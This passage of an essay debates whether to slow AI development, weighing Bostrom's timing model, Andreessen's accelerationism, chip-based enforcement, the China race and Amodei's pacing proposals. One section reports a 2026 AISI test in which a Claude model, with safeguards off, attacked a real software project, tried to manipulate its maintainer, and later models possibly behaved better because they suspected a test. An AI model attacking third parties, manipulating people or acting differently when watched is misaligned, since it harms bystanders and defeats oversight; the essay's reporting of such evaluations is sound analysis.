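A heart patient chooses surgery for themselves, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill everyone who had said no. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that the calculation leaves the decision to a social planner and doesn't account for the patient's wishes.

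Bostrom replied that people can weigh the risks and benefits of an operation without settling who should make the decision, and that doing so may help whoever does. This is a good defence of doing the arithmetic, but the analogy still fails because the usual reason for letting a patient take a 20% risk of death is that the patient has agreed to it.

Kulveit also objected that people want things that years of healthy life don't measure, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom thinks love for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may favour a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may favour an earlier one for their grandparents'. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom points out that the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that a wish for the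 world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" put off.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the paper's moral stance to that of someone who would kill any number of people to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more complicated ethics. He replied to Habryka that it is useful to work out what follows from various positions that philosophers take seriously.

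In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version of the view on which whether an act is permissible depends wholly on how it affects particular people. On this version, a drowning stranger whom nobody rescues has a complaint, but happy people who never come into existence don't.

Some readers of Bostrom's paper also defended speed for the sake of people now alive. One argued that most people care far more about themselves and their families than about distant descendants. This reader cited falling birth rates, politicians' focus on the problems of living people, and a survey whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. On this view, the billions who would suffer from slower medical progress include everyone's parents, and it would be wrong to sacrifice them for people who may never exist.

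That is good evidence that most people are not willing to give up everything for the far future. But even a much weaker concern for future generations changes how long it is best to wait. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for that concern. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, and can expect 1,120 years of life. The less selfish group would wait 11 years and can expect 1,008 years of life. The longer wait lowers the risk of killing everyone from about 19% to 6%.

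### If future people count

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion from the impersonal point of view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that each second of delay in settling the stars forgoes at least a hundred trillion potential lives, but argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

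Few people could accept that number as a guide to policy. If potential people count fully, there are so many of them that the interests of everyone now alive barely affect the result, and defenders of the person-affecting view reject the calculation for that reason alone. A calculation can give future people some weight without going that far, as the 11-year wait shows.

Andreessen cannot easily make that objection, because he also hopes for tens of billions of future people. Given that hope, an AI that might end humanity threatens far more lives than would be lost to a delay of ten or twenty years. His accusation of murder therefore holds only if the probability of catastrophe is close to zero or slowing down would not reduce it.

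## The argument that restraint is needless, futile or dangerous

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published four months before the manifesto, Andreessen argues that the risk is negligible and that slowing down would not help. He considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four, accepts the fifth, and adds a worry of his own, that China will win. He wrote with politicians in mind, and told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

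### Whether AI can want anything

Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but that AI isn't alive and so has no goals and no reason to kill anyone.

But a thing can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program probably has no desires, yet it finds the moves that trap its opponent's king. For safety, it matters whether a system chooses actions because of where they lead. Developers now train AI models to do this, since an agent that can't work towards a result over many steps is not much use. Machines can also do terrible harm without having any goal, as the Chernobyl reactor did when it exploded.

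Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that its account of AI keeps changing. Andreessen first describes AI as a program like any other, then as a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, and a few pages later as only code again. He could reply that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, whatever it feels. That seems reasonable, but a machine could then be "hostile" in the same sense.

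Andreessen also complains that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was close. These are good questions, and in June 2023 the answers were thin. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown without causing one. They test the pumps and valves and work out how failures could combine. Researchers can likewise test whether AI models break rules to finish a task, deceive their supervisors or evade monitoring.

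One such test went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to manipulate its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, uninvolved person, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

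This case makes it hard to maintain that AI is no more dangerous than a toaster. The model pursued a result by means it could itself identify as harmful, and it didn't need to be alive to do so. The case is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the testers had removed safeguards and attacking one software project is very far from overpowering humanity. For AI to do that, it would have to become far more capable, developers would have to fail to correct this kind of behaviour, and everyone else would have to fail to stop it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which may mean that training is fixing the fault. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have occurred only because they suspected a test.

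Andreessen doesn't say what would falsify his prediction that AI will not kill us. If misconduct in tests doesn't count against it, he should explain what would.

Andreessen's views on jobs, inequality and speech are less relevant to superintelligence. In the essay as a16z published it, he dismisses the outsourcing panic of the 2000s because the world had more jobs than ever by 2019. NonZero Newsletter objected that a global total can't show whether American workers lost out. He expects greed to spread AI to everyone, and later called it "hyperdemocratizing" because some 600 million people use it. NonZero Newsletter's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* compares this claim to praising the free screens in Orwell's *1984*. He also warns that rules against a few terrible outputs will grow until a small elite decides what AI may say. That could happen, but it is a reason to keep speech codes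 out of safety law.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited from it because they sold drink illegally. Andreessen compares the Baptists to people who sincerely expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few large companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right.

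Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger than before.

Dodd-Frank plainly didn't shrink the big banks, but their size alone doesn't show that they captured the law. The assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, rose by nearly 80%, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023. The American economy grew by nearly 90% in dollar terms over the same years.

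Regulatory capture is still a serious risk for AI, since companies with large legal departments can more easily afford expensive paperwork. But this is mostly an argument about how to write the rules. A rule that applied only to the very largest training runs would exempt almost every start-up.

Andreessen also questions the motives of people who warn about AI. He suggests that some exaggerate the danger to make their own work look important, some earn a living by raising alarm, and some belong to an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen cites as evidence of people "paid to attack AI". It led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. Jacobs also complains that Andreessen never examines his own financial motives.

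A financial stake in AI doesn't settle who is right, though. The venture capital firm Point Nine also invests in AI start-ups, and its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees with everything Andreessen says about AI's benefits but rejects his treatment of the risks.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Misuse is the only common fear about AI that Andreessen shares. His remedies are existing law and defensive AI, and he says he knows of no proposed bad use that isn't already illegal. Even if he is right, punishment deters only people who expect to be caught and fear the penalty. It would do little to stop someone from releasing an engineered virus if they didn't plan to survive it.

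He rejects a ban as hopeless and tyrannical. AI is "math and code", he says, and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He argues that stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer and sent "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize graphics chips.

Chips are much harder to copy than code. Training a leading model takes a data centre with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that wanted to limit the largest training runs could start with a few factories and a modest number of very large data centres, without monitoring personal computers.

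Andreessen's argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Training also becomes more efficient over time, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and after enough years they would be inspecting quite small machines. A halt of a year or two to the largest training runs therefore looks enforceable without the surveillance that Andreessen describes, if the main governments agree to it. A permanent ban might well lead to something close to that surveillance.

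Verdon and Bayeslord argue that a society is too complex for any central authority to model, so attempts to steer it will go wrong in ways the authority can't foresee. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against planned economies. The argument works well against officials who want to choose which AI products people need. It works less well against a simple prohibition, since governments took lead out of petrol without a model of the whole economy.

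Verdon adds that safety rules concentrate power. An agency that decided who could build the strongest AI would tempt a government to abuse that power. But power is concentrating even without such an agency, because only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs. Most people who owned the "personal" AI Verdon wants would depend on one of those companies for the next version.

### How a pause could backfire

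Bostrom has warned that even an enforceable pause could do harm. Careless developers catch up if only the careful ones obey it. If chip factories keep working through a halt in training, developers may have enough spare hardware at the end to make one sudden leap instead of several smaller steps that safety researchers could study. Governments might also move the work into secret military programmes. And a pause that came before there was a dangerous system to examine could use up public patience before the time when a pause would help most.

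AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects objections to restraint. One is that safety work may go best just before developers build the risky system, which agrees with Bostrom's advice to save the pause until AGI exists. Another is that slowing down is futile because people will "probably just die a few years later". This is an odd reason for speed, since three more years for eight billion people would be 24 billion years of life.

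Most of these dangers depend on how the pause is designed. They weigh heavily against a long halt in one country, and much less against a short halt that the leading countries have agreed on and can verify.

### The race with China

Such an agreement would have to include China, and Andreessen considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. He says the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that system across the world. He wants the United States and its allies to adopt "We win, they lose," the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War.

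China is a long way behind in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between China and the United States. The estimate is also some evidence that governments could keep track of very large data centres, since Epoch made it without any power to inspect either site.

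The gap between the models is much smaller. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American systems by months. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, in December 2026 as an American alternative, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

If the race depends mostly on hardware, America could pause briefly without losing its lead, because China could not build enough chips in a few months to overtake it. If ideas matter more and spread quickly, America could lose its lead by pausing for a few months. But then racing wouldn't give it lasting dominance either, since each American advance would reach China a few months later.

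The race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If nobody can, it hardly matters whose laboratory gets there first. A party that wants AI in order to control people has strong reasons to avoid AI that it can't control, so the two governments may have more to negotiate about than Andreessen allows. Reagan himself signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

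### Progress with brakes

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Andreessen is too intelligent for some of these arguments, and in *The Dial of Progress* he suggests why Andreessen might make them anyway. Perhaps Andreessen believes that public debate can turn only one dial, which sets how much progress is allowed in everything from AI to housing. On this view, a narrow exception for extinction risk would be ideal but is too subtle to be politically possible. Any warning therefore turns the whole dial down, and the resulting rules protect established companies and obstruct useful products without preventing the disaster. If there were only one dial, Mowshowitz would turn it up very high, despite the risk from AI. But he thinks people who insist on details can sometimes get more than one, and that during the Covid pandemic they won somewhat saner rules on masks and outdoor gatherings.

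Vitalik Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which kinds to speed up, favouring those that help defence more than attack and don't require a central authority, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims. He treats AI as a special case because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, in case they needed more time.

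Buterin and Verdon, who debated each other in April 2026, both fear a single power that controls the strongest AI. Verdon would guard against this by putting AI in everybody's hands. Buterin also wants defences to be ready before dangerous capabilities spread. Andreessen's plan includes defensive AI too, but he would develop everything else at full speed alongside it. Buterin's approach, d/acc, is difficult because the same ability can often be used for both attack and defence. A model that finds software flaws for people to fix can also find them for a thief, and in biology a virus may spread in weeks while a vaccine takes months. Defence would need a head start, which requires somebody to hold back the technology's offensive uses.

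Other writers argue for caution on accelerationist grounds. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a military saying that unhurried movements save time because they prevent fumbles. The history of nuclear power gives the idea some support. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public opposition and stricter rules helped to stall construction in much of the West. Someone who wants AI's benefits soon has good reason to fear that an AI accident could have a similar effect.

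In 2026 two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed an open letter about how to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and creating the option to slow down is a good response. An accelerationist could accept the first claim and deny the other two.

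Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the argument that delaying AI means deaths it could have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he concludes that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and adds that progress will still seem fast.

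Amodei is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models at an increasing rate. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the voluntary wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

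Häggström, who had objected to Bostrom's silence on consent, was scathing about Amodei's plan. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. The voluntary wait would then add at most 84 days in total, and perhaps less, because people and older models can continue the research during it. The legal version would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to Bostrom's 16-month pause but spread over several pauses.

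Any speed limit contradicts Andreessen's 2023 plan, in which big companies build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". His theory would also make Amodei an obvious suspect for a bootlegger, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But the wait applies to a company whose new model advances the frontier, so it slows the leader most and gives rivals time to catch up, which makes it an unlikely way to build a cartel. In July, before Amodei had published either essay, Verdon complained that every current proposal had the wrong scope. This proposal covers a single step inside a few companies, which is about as narrow as a rule on frontier AI can be. Enforcing it would be intrusive, however, because an inspector can count chips from outside a company but has to look inside to learn which model is doing its research.

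Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will move if nobody slows it. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter's opponents want AI to go fast, but that they have in mind a speed that is enormous by historical standards yet "not all that fast" compared with what its supporters expect. Andreessen fits that description. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, because eight billion people make the world messy. If so, a 90-day wait would cause few deaths, since hospitals and drug trials would delay the cures for much longer. But if AI does begin to improve itself within weeks, those 90 days may be the only chance to examine a model before it helps design its successor.
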